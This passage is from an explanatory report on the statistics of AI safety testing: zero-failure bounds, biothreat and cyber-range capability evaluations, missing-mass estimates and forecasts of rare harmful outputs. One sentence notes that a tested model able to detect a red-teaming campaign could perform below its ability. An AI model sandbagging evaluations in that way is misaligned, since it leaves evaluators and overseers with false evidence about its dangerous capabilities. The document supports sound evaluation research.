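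Jin and colleagues used an AI model to grade the replies and compared a sample of its marks with those of three experts. The grader ranked the replies in roughly the same order as the experts, but its marks averaged 23.8 points higher for defence and 18.4 points higher for harm on a 100-point scale. Taken at face value, the defence marks would make the tested models seem better protected than the experts judged them to be. The researchers therefore use the marks only to rank models.

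### Testing the stages of a task

An evaluator who wants to know what a model can accomplish can have it carry out parts of a task. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, propose seven principles for testing AI agents, which are models with access to tools such as web search and a place to run code. The tasks should:

- measure abilities that could contribute to serious biological harm, while giving away as little dangerous information as possible;
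- test the model as an agent;
- cover a range of abilities;
- correspond, taken together, to steps on a route to harm;
- have objective grading, preferably by a program;
- run fast enough to keep up with new models;
- include results from human experts for comparison.

The Biothreat Benchmark also follows the stages of an attack, but its prompts ask for information. In ABC-Bench the agent has to produce something that works, such as a design or a program.

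Liu and colleagues gave three such tasks to eight models, with ten runs each, and to experienced biologists who could also program. The experts had up to five hours per task and no AI help, and they averaged 33%, 22% and 20% on the three tasks. Every model that attempted a task beat the median expert. Some models got perfect scores on the two tasks with well-documented methods, but models did worst on the task with no published method.

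That task was also the most sensitive. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time, so the benchmark does not measure how well they could do it. For one of the other tasks, the researchers also ran a model's programs on a laboratory robot. All three attempts worked, a higher success rate than in simulation. The researchers suspect this was because the model did not always check its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory a person passed the error messages back to it until the program ran.

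The three tasks do not cover every step of the route. Even if they did, an evaluator would need a rule for turning separate results into an estimate for the whole. Anterola and colleagues use a standard one:

$$P_{\text{success}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_K$$

Here $p_k$ is the chance of completing step $k$ for someone who has completed all the earlier steps. Five steps with a 90% chance each give a 59% chance of completing them all. If one of the five has only a 5% chance, the total cannot exceed 5%, however good the model is at the others. Having a second method for a step raises the chance of completing it. If the two methods have independent chances of 30% and 40%, the chance of completing the step is $1-(0.7\times0.6)$, or 58%.

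Benchmarks rarely measure the probabilities that this rule requires. If each step is tested with the earlier steps already done correctly, the result may not apply to someone who made mistakes in them. For example, a mechanic who has put a wheel back slightly crooked will find the brakes harder to adjust. Success on different steps may also be correlated. A model that completes each of five steps in 90% of runs could complete all five in as few as 50% of runs, if no two failures occur in the same run, or as many as 90%, if all five steps fail in the same runs.

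### Do scores on the parts predict the whole?

In biology, benchmark scores are currently a poor guide to what novices can do with a model's help. Epoch AI notes that models have reached top scores even on benchmarks aimed at practical laboratory skills. Yet in a laboratory trial, novices with models completed the core tasks no more often than those without, although they did better at most intermediate steps. Anterola and colleagues tried to set a numerical danger threshold for biology using expected harm, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm from each success, but they concluded that the available evidence was too limited.

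Evaluators can test whole tasks more easily in computer security, because they can build a practice network and let a model attack it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, calls such a network a cyber range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which imitates the network of a well-protected company. Designers planted a weakness in earlier ranges for models to find, but they planted none in Zero Energy.

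GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the cyber range's network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The models received a goal and no further guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

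Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the conditions of the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do, not what members of the public can get from them. The network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, and one standard security feature was off for technical reasons. Unlike most companies' networks, it was small, had no real users and did not rely on cloud services. The goal was narrow, and a configuration error let the models reach the inner systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so even this test of a whole attack left out a stage its designers had planned.

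Tests of smaller tasks had shown that GPT-6 Astra was much stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, but would not have predicted a change from no successes to success in every completed run. On Irregular's full attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 separate challenges at least once, but neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges on real software and hardware.

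Under the multiplication rule, a gradual improvement at each step can produce a sudden improvement in a model's ability to complete a whole attack. If an attack has 20 steps and the model's chance of success at each rises from 80% to 99%, its chance of completing the attack rises from about 1% to 82%. These numbers are invented, and a real agent can retry a failed step, but the example shows why evaluators should be careful about treating a moderate score on the individual steps as reassurance.

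Whole-task tests also have a coverage problem. All the runs on Zero Energy used one network and one goal, so they are strong evidence that the models can break into that network and weaker evidence about others. A failure is also hard to interpret, since GPT-5.6 Sol's result would have been the same whether it got stuck at the beginning or just before the end. An evaluator who also scores each stage can see how close a failing model came and which missing ability its successor would need to succeed.

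## What does a test with no failures show about rare failures?

GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into AISI's Zero Energy network, and that record looked reassuring until the next model arrived. It was a zero-failure result, meaning that the evaluator observed no failures in the test run. In a safety test, a correct answer to a dangerous question counts as a failure. A zero-failure result is the best outcome such a test can have, but it only limits how common failures can be. People easily take it to mean that failures do not happen.

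The usual margin of error, $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, doesn't give that limit because it is zero whenever the pass rate is 100%, whether the test had five questions or 5,000. Statisticians use a different calculation instead.

### From no failures to an upper bound

Let $p$ now stand for the model's true failure rate, the share of questions in the sampling frame on which it would fail. If the evaluator draws one question at random, the model passes with probability $1-p$. If she draws $n$ questions independently, it passes all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. She then looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

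$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Any higher failure rate would make a run with no failures even less likely, so she can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than this bound.

| Questions, all passed | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
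| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% |
| 2,100 | 0.143% | 0.143% |

Clopper and Pearson published the exact method in 1934. The shortcut, known as the rule of three, goes back to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reporting no complications in more than 30 cases.

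The exact method also works when the model fails. One failure in 520 questions raises the upper bound from 0.57% to about 0.9%. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), some regulators insist on exact intervals because the true confidence level never falls below the stated one. Exact intervals are usually wider than approximate ones.

Published bounds also differ because some researchers calculate a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% for the upper end and raises the bound from 3/n to roughly 3.7/n. C3LLM therefore reported an upper bound of 7.1% after 50 conversations without a failure, when the one-sided method would have given 5.8%.

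The 95% is how often the method gives a bound that holds, over many uses. It is not the probability that this model's failure rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe beforehand. Like any margin of error, the bound applies only to the sampling frame.

### What 520 clean prompts rule out

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to AI safety benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a model that passes them all has an upper bound of 0.57% on its failure rate, or about one failure in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts still has a 59% chance of passing all 520. Kaur calls this false certification and calculates how often it would happen at other failure rates and test sizes.

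| True failure rate | Chance of passing all of 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

An evaluator who wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a model needs 299 prompts if the model fails on 1 in 100, and 2,995 if it fails on 1 in 1,000. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Rare failures still matter when many people use a model. If the failure rate were at the 0.57% bound, a million requests like those in the test would produce about 5,700 failures.

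A clean result is strong evidence about common failures, so Kaur disagrees with critics who conclude from such figures that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 prompts or 1 in 200. If the model passes all 520 prompts, the lower rate becomes about 14 times as likely as the higher one, and she should be about 93% sure of it. If the two rates were instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result would raise her confidence in the lower rate only from 50% to 56%.

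Kaur adds that at a 1% failure rate, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. But a model with that rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even one failure is fewer than expected and favours the lower rate. When the choice is between failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, one failure counts against the model and outweighs a clean result. A reproducible failure also proves that the model can produce the dangerous output, which no number of passes can rule out.

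### Comparing two models

Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the last one, which takes far more prompts than bounding one model's failure rate. Bounding the rate at 1% takes 299 prompts with no failures. Kaur estimates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is only 22.6%, because the old model would fail about five times on average and the new one between two and three times, and a gap that small can easily disappear or reverse by chance.

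Even a perfect score may not show that a new model is safer than an old one. Suppose the old model fails on four of 520 prompts and the new one fails on none. If the two were equally safe and their results independent, all four failures would still come from the old model about 6% of the time. With five failures instead of four, the figure drops to 3%.

Anthropic reported in its 2023 announcement, *Claude 2*, that Claude 2 was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses. To judge such a claim, readers need to know how many times each model failed. If the claim rested on four failures by Claude 2 and eight by Claude 1.3 in tests of equal size, chance would produce a gap at least that large in Claude 2's favour about one time in five, even if the models were equally safe.

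### A bound for every part of the domain

A test with no failures can put a tight bound on the failure rate across a whole domain but only a loose one on the rate in each part. An illustrative benchmark might have 27 parts and 1,010 prompts, the numbers of elements and final prompts in the Biothreat Benchmark. The example assumes that the prompts are independent and evenly spread across the parts, and that the result is perfect, which was not the case in the real benchmark's pilot.

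If a model passes all 1,010 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate across the whole domain is 0.3%. But each part of the domain has only about 37 prompts, so the bound for any one part is nearly 8%. A model could fail on 7.8% of prompts in one part and none in the other 26, and its average failure rate would still be only 0.29%. To lower the bound to 1% for every part, the evaluator needs 299 passes in each, or 8,073 in all.

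Even 8,073 prompts give 95% confidence only for each part taken separately. Suppose an evaluator declares that the failure rate is below 1% in every part where she sees no failures. If the true rate were just over 1% in all 27 parts, she would have about a 75% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% risk by 27, which raises the requirement to 627 prompts per part, or 16,929 in total. She can avoid the extra prompts by deciding in advance to make no claim unless all 27 parts are free of failures, because any part with a failure rate above 1% would then have at least a 95% chance of preventing the claim. Under that rule, however, a failure in one part leaves her unable to make a claim about the other 26.

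She also shouldn't average the bounds for the parts to get a bound for the whole domain. Averaging 27 bounds of 7.8% gives 7.8%, although the same data support a bound of 0.3%. The average is so high because it assumes that every part's failure rate is at its upper bound at the same time. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three estimates compounds pessimism in this way.

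An evaluator who cannot run 8,073 prompts can concentrate on the most important parts. With 1,010 prompts, she could put 299 into each of three decisive parts and have 113 left for the other 24. The bound would be 1% for each decisive part and around 50% for each of the rest, so this makes sense only if she has good reasons to think those three parts are decisive.

### Related prompts carry less information

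All these figures assume independent prompts, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from a few templates or by rewording the same request. Statisticians allow for the overlap by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would carry as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the average number of prompts in a group. The correlation $\rho$ is 0 when the result for one prompt doesn't help predict the others in its group, and 1 when all the prompts in a group always have the same result.

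Suppose the bicycle evaluator has 520 prompts in 52 groups, each with ten versions of one request, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The denominator is $1+9\times0.5=5.5$, so her 520 prompts give about as much information as 95 independent ones. By the rule of three, a test with no failures then gives a bound of about 3.2%, more than five times the 0.57% for independent prompts.

Kaur warns that this is only an approximation, because the exact method needs a whole number of independent trials. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from group to group. In this example it gives a bound of about 2.0%, which is lower than the rough figure but still more than three times the bound that ignores the grouping.

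If no prompt produces a failure, the evaluator cannot estimate the correlation $\rho$ from her results, because they don't show whether failures would cluster within groups. She has to estimate it from other models that did fail, or assume the worst case, $\rho=1$. In that case, her 520 prompts count as 52 and the bound rises to 5.6%.

### Repeated answers are not new prompts

Evaluators can also inflate the size of a test by asking each question several times. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 technical description of the model. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts, and four led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The failure rate was 1.2% per prompt, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

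But Claude 2 had answered each prompt five times, for a total of 1,640 responses. The card does not give the number of harmful responses, so nobody can calculate the failure rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience. Dividing four by 1,640 to get 0.24% would be wrong because the four are prompts, and one prompt can draw several harmful responses. The card mentions that in one of the four cases, the problem appeared in about half of the responses.

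Counting repeated answers as independent also makes a clean result look stronger than it is. If all 1,640 responses had been harmless, that method would have given an upper bound of 0.18% on the failure rate. If the five answers to each prompt always agreed, the correct bound would be 0.91%, based on 328 prompts. Repeated answers still help find failures that happen only some of the time. If a prompt draws a harmful response one time in five, sampling it once will miss the problem 80% of the time, and sampling it five times will miss it 33% of the time.

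### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers faced the problem of proving that failures are extremely rare long before anyone tested language models. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation ($10^{-9}$ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered this a reasonable target. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. They asked how anyone could show that a program had met this target.

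They imagined a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and an observer who starts with no useful beliefs about its failure rate. If the rate is constant, the probability that the program runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, this probability is one half, so a program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running perfectly for the next 1,000. An observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years on one machine, to give the program an even chance of running perfectly for another billion. Similarly, a model that has passed 520 independent prompts has roughly an even chance of passing the next 520.

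Anyone who is much more confident than this must be relying on other evidence, such as the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini show how little a short record contributes. If all of a developer's previous $n$ products met the requirement, and the observer had no earlier opinion, the probability that the next one will is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes out of ten, that probability is 92%, and the calculation assumes the new product resembles the old ones. A new AI model may differ from its predecessor in the abilities the evaluator is worried about.

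The calculation should also include other evidence if it is good. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argued in 2002 that a cautious upper bound can lead to bad decisions when people use it as if it were the best estimate. It recommends stating prior information openly and showing the full range of uncertainty instead. This is hard to do for safety tests because experts disagree about how likely a model is to be dangerous before any testing.

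Computing has become much cheaper since 1993, so engineers can simulate far more hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that this had shifted the practical limits, and noted that they had never set a fixed one. But they thought the main doubt would then be about the testing equipment and whatever decides if an output is correct, which in an AI test is usually the grader. If a grader catches a random 70% of failures, 520 clean results give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.82% instead of 0.57%. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of prompts will reveal it.

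The aircraft industry had a numerical target. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, complain that the main AI regulations have none. They propose that a regulator set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs before anyone calculates a bound. Otherwise a developer can run a test and then declare whatever bound it reached acceptable. The paper's statistical tools measure accidental errors but do not cover deliberate attacks, which are the main concern with hazardous knowledge.

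### Learning more from each trial

An evaluator can also make each trial more informative. Suppose an expert's red-teaming campaign would get dangerous help from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. Finding nothing is then nine times as likely with the acceptable model as with the unsafe one. Kaur calculates that an evaluator using an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get equally strong evidence for a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000.

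The advantage depends on the difference between the two percentages. If the campaign also succeeded against acceptable models 85% of the time, finding nothing would favour the acceptable model by a factor of only 1.5. The evaluator has to count the campaign as one trial, however many messages the expert sends, because each message depends on the replies before it.

These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to get. To estimate the 90%, an evaluator would run the same campaign against a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur finds that laboratories often have such models but almost never report the result. The estimate would be too high if the model under test could detect that the campaign was a test and perform below its ability.

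### Clean results for tasks with several steps

For an AI agent, what a clean result means also depends on what happens after the agent gets stuck. Evaluators often divide a dangerous task into milestones, start the agent at each one and see whether it reaches the next. The result is clean if it never does. But a deployed agent may try many times, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the risk from repeated attempts depends heavily on how much progress the agent keeps when an attempt fails.

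Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a 2024 evaluation in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models tried a task with four milestones. Each model made ten unguided attempts at every milestone and failed all 40. The researchers calculated, at a confidence level of 97.5%, how many attempts at individual milestones a deployed agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%.

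| What the agent keeps after a failed attempt | Attempts covered by the same clean record |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so it starts again from the beginning | 169, or 185 by a more exact computer calculation |
| Every milestone it has already reached | 10 |

The zero-failure formula explains most of the difference. Suppose the agent has the same chance $p$ of passing every milestone. The probability of forty failures in forty attempts is $(1-p)^{40}$, which equals 2.5% when $p$ is about 8.8%. An agent that loses all its progress when it fails must pass all four milestones in a row, and its chance of doing so from any one starting point is $p^4$, or about 0.006%. Such a run could start at $B-3$ places in $B$ attempts, so the total chance is at most $(B-3)p^4$, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.

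An agent that keeps its progress needs four successes, but they don't have to be consecutive. With ten attempts and an 8.8% chance of success on each, it has about a 0.8% chance of getting at least four. An eleventh attempt raises that chance above 1%. A bicycle mechanic usually keeps her progress, since failing to adjust the brakes does not undo the tyre she has already fitted. A software agent that can save its files may also keep its progress.

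Both limits assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than it was from the evaluator's prepared starting point. A test with no failures doesn't show whether this is true. The assumption is false if the agent learns from its mistakes or if a common cause makes several attempts succeed together. The calculation also leaves out any route that skips a milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier research in which milestone-based estimates were sometimes lower than the rate at which agents completed the whole task.

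## Can statistics estimate what a test has missed?

An evaluator cannot list topics she has not thought of, but if she draws her questions at random from those people really ask, the sample contains evidence about what she has not seen. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the total probability of all the kinds of question that do not appear in the sample. Suppose a random sample of questions about bicycles contains none about tandems, bells or child seats. If these are the only missing topics and make up 3%, 1% and 2% of the bicycle questions people ask, the missing mass is 6%.

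### Counting the topics seen once

The standard estimate came out of wartime code-breaking. I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample, $f_1$, divided by the sample size:

$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose the evaluator sorts 500 random questions by topic and finds 40 topics with exactly one question each. She divides 40 by 500 and estimates that about 8% of future questions will fall in topics that her sample does not contain.

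Taking one of the 500 questions out at random and treating it as the next to arrive shows why topics seen once matter. The question's topic is new only if no other question covered it, which is true of 40 of the 500 questions, or 8%.

The estimate is fairly accurate on average. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, showed that its mean squared error is at most about $0.608/n$ for any distribution of topics, where $n$ is the number of questions. With 500 questions, that bound gives a typical error of at most about 3.5 percentage points. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimate closely tracked the true value in simulations with 100 kinds.

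The guaranteed margin of error is much wider than the typical error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the same estimate to facts that appear once in training data, gives a bound that holds for every distribution. For 500 questions and 95% confidence, the bound is 23 percentage points in either direction. The evaluator's best estimate of the missing mass is still 8%, but she can guarantee only that it is below about 31%.

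### Random draws from a defined stream

Like the usual margin of error, these estimates require independent random draws from one defined stream, such as the questions that users sent to a particular model last month. A set of questions written by experts does not meet this condition, so the formula can give absurd results.

The long bicycle test, for example, had ten questions on each of 18 topics and none on tyres or brake adjustment. No topic appears exactly once, so the formula gives a missing mass of zero, although the two missing topics make up 55% of the questions people are likely to ask. If the evaluator had written one question on each of 180 topics, the formula would give 100%, even if she had left nothing out. Both numbers depend only on how she planned the test. The same calculation for BioTIER's 29 dangerous themes would also give zero, whether or not a theme is missing, because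 each of the 29 has at least five prompts.

Benchmark builders also tend to remove near-duplicates. This makes sense when they want variety, but it removes the evidence the estimate depends on, because repeated topics indicate that a stream is running out of new ones.

Failure rates depend on the stream in the same way. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) treat the probability of a failure as depending on both the model and the distribution of prompts. They estimated how often 12 models give excessively long answers to prompts from artificial distributions, and the estimated rates varied substantially with the distribution.

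### Finer topics leave more unseen

Like topic coverage, the missing mass depends on what counts as a topic, even with random draws. An evaluator could sort the same 500 bicycle questions in several ways:

| How she sorts the questions | Kinds seen once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| All as "bicycle repair" | 0 | 0% |
| By part | 40 | 8% |
| By part and fault | 190 | 38% |
| By exact wording | 500 | 100% |

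Each estimate is reasonable, but they measure different things. Almost every future question will have new wording, but few will concern a part of the domain that has not come up before. A claim that a test has missed "8% of the domain" is therefore incomplete without the list of topics used to calculate it.

The effect is just as large in real data. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) collected short phrases that improve an instruction to a language model, such as "no filler words". They used the Good–Turing estimate to track when further sampling stopped producing new phrases. Under a strict definition of "the same phrase", almost every phrase was new and the estimate stayed near 100%. Under a looser definition, phrases began to repeat and the supply looked finite. They conclude that whether sampling appears to exhaust the phrases depends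 on how phrases are grouped, not on the task.

A single question is also thin evidence about how a model handles a topic. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore set a minimum number of observations, $\tau$, and add up the probability of every kind of situation that falls short of it:

$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_{x:\,N_n(x)<\tau} P(x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$, and $N_n(x)$ is how many times it appears in $n$ observations. When $\tau$ is 1, the blind-spot mass is the missing mass. Pal and colleagues applied the idea to wearable motion sensors and hospital records, not to language models. In both, about 95% of the probability lay in situations with fewer than five observations. For the hospital data, this means about 261 of 275 admissions had a main diagnosis that appeared at most four times.

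They take the agreement between two such different fields as evidence of a general pattern, but the result depends heavily on how finely they divided the data. In one set of sensor data, splitting 14 activities into 44 and then 78 situations increased the blind-spot mass although the recordings were the same, and the 95% figure for sensors comes from an especially fine division. Their calculation also uses each situation's share of the sample as its probability, so a situation that never appeared gets a probability of zero. With a threshold of one, the calculation would always give zero, and an evaluator would still need the Good–Turing estimate for the topics she has never seen.

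### How many topics are missing?

The ecologists' version of this problem is to estimate how many species live in a forest after seeing only some of them. Anne Chao's 1984 method uses the number of species seen once, $f_1$, and the number seen twice, $f_2$. In a form that corrects for small samples, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = S + \frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)}$$

where $S$ is the number of species seen so far. If the 500 bicycle questions cover 120 topics, with 40 seen once and 25 seen twice, the estimate is $120 + (40\times39)/(2\times26) = 150$. At least 30 topics are probably still missing. Topic coverage is then at most about 80%, while probability coverage is about 92%, because the missing topics are mostly rare ones.

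Chao's method estimates a minimum, and the true number may be far higher. A thousand other topics that each account for one question in 100,000 would together contribute only about five questions to the sample, so the evaluator would hardly notice them. The estimate can also be unstable. For one of their tasks, Spangher and colleagues estimated a total of 337 phrases, but leaving out one sampling run at a time produced estimates from 159 to 498. When a stronger AI model proposed the phrases, the estimate rose to 1,061. They stress that such a total covers only what the sampling process used could eventually find. If a safety evaluator has an AI model generate random questions, her estimate likewise cannot include topics that the model never raises.

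### A rare topic can carry most of the harm

Missing mass measures how often unseen topics come up, which may have little to do with how much harm they could do. Suppose an ordinary bicycle question carries one unit of harm. One rare topic, rejoining a snapped frame, makes up 0.1% of questions but carries 1,000 units per question. That topic accounts for half of all the expected harm, yet a random sample of 500 questions has about a 61% chance of missing it. If the sample misses it, the topic adds only 0.1 percentage points to the missing mass.

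Pal and colleagues propose multiplying each situation's probability by a weight for its risk. In their example of a device that recognises movements, a fall has five times the weight of walking. This works for situations that somebody has listed, but no one can assign a weight to a topic that no one has thought of. Rare kinds can also matter more than common ones. On four of the five tasks that Spangher and colleagues checked, phrases that appeared only once improved the instructions more than phrases that appeared at least three times.

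A missing mass of 8% could also consist of one fairly common topic or of hundreds of very rare ones. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, address this by putting an upper bound on the most common kind that has not yet appeared. Their starting point is the zero-failure bound, adjusted for the number of kinds. If there are $K$ possible topics, then with 95% confidence no unseen topic has a probability above

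$$\frac{\ln(K/0.05)}{n}$$

With 150 topics and 500 questions, the limit is 1.6%, compared with 0.6% for a single topic chosen in advance. The evaluator has to count all 150 topics, even those that appeared, because she did not know beforehand which would be missing. Lowering the limit to 0.1%, the frequency of the snapped-frame topic, would take about 8,000 questions.

Colombi and colleagues tighten this bound by using the pattern of what has appeared. They also prove that when the number of kinds has no limit, no useful bound can depend on the sample size alone, so the evaluator must use the data. In simulations, they compared their bounds with a rule from ecology that stops sampling once the estimated missing mass falls to 1%. In communities with few very rare species, sampling under the ecology rule usually stopped before finding every species present in at least 0.5% of samples. In one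 such case, it missed about a tenth of those species.

None of this changes the bound on the overall failure rate. If a model passes all 500 random questions, the 0.6% bound already covers unseen topics, because questions on those topics could have been drawn. But the failures that the bound allows could all be in those topics.

### Questions that fail only occasionally

A test can miss rare failures even on the questions it includes, because a model's answers to the same question vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when they took one answer to each, but 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful response when they took 10,000 answers to each. Most of those requests have only a small chance of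 drawing a harmful answer on any one attempt, so the model is not harmful 74% of the time.

Such large samples also magnify grading errors. If the AI model that judged the answers flagged one in every 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, that alone would make about 63% of the requests appear to fail. But grading errors probably don't explain most of the result, because the same judge found harmful answers to only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo 3 7B.

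Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues use fewer samples through importance sampling, in which the tester makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose she wants to know the chance of a six on a fair die but throws a loaded die that shows six half the time. A six is three times as likely on the loaded die, so she counts each six as a third of a six. On average, her estimate is $\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{3}=\frac{1}{6}$, the chance of a six on the fair die.

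The researchers' loaded die is an altered version of the model that fails more often. With it, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the results of ordinary sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method is unbiased, which means its estimates would be right on average over many repetitions. But a single estimate is not an upper bound, because it can be much too low if the altered model seldom produces a kind of failure that the original does. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which most outside evaluators of commercial models lack.

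The most worrying result is that rephrasing a request often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another AI model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate rose from about one in eight million to 28% for the worst version. Even a very precise estimate for one question may be a poor guide to another question on the same topic.

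### Forecasting from the worst questions

Since risk varies so much between questions, most of it may come from a few that are especially likely to make the model fail. A larger set of questions will usually include riskier ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict how a model will behave when it receives far more questions than an evaluator can test. They rely on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

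They first estimate each test question's failure probability. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one question in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, they expect it to follow

$$-\ln Q(n) = C n^{-k}$$

They fit the constants $C$ and $k$ to the ten most failure-prone test questions, then extend the curve to larger numbers of questions. In the table's invented case, every tenfold increase in questions reduces $-\ln Q$ by a quarter.

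| Number of questions | Failure probability of the worst question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

If the evaluator had sampled only one answer to each of the 1,000 test questions, she would probably have seen no failures. But the forecast is that a service receiving 100,000 questions will probably get one that fails about 2% of the time.

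Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on AI-written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, which is a more dangerous error than being too high. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, not just the worst ones, was too low in 72% of cases.

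The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. A smaller test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the method was right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

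The forecasts account for a larger number of questions than the test contained, but they assume that those questions come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues checked them only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas popular models receive billions of queries a day. Each forecast is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual question can change it considerably.

Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts with their own probability estimates. They used a random 30% of 7,725 rephrased requests as the test and predicted the worst risks among the other 70% reasonably well. But all the rephrasings came from the same 309 requests, so nearly every request in the other 70% also had a version in the test. The result is good evidence that the method can predict the effect of new wording, but much weaker evidence that it can predict risk on a new topic.

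### Lower bounds and upper bounds

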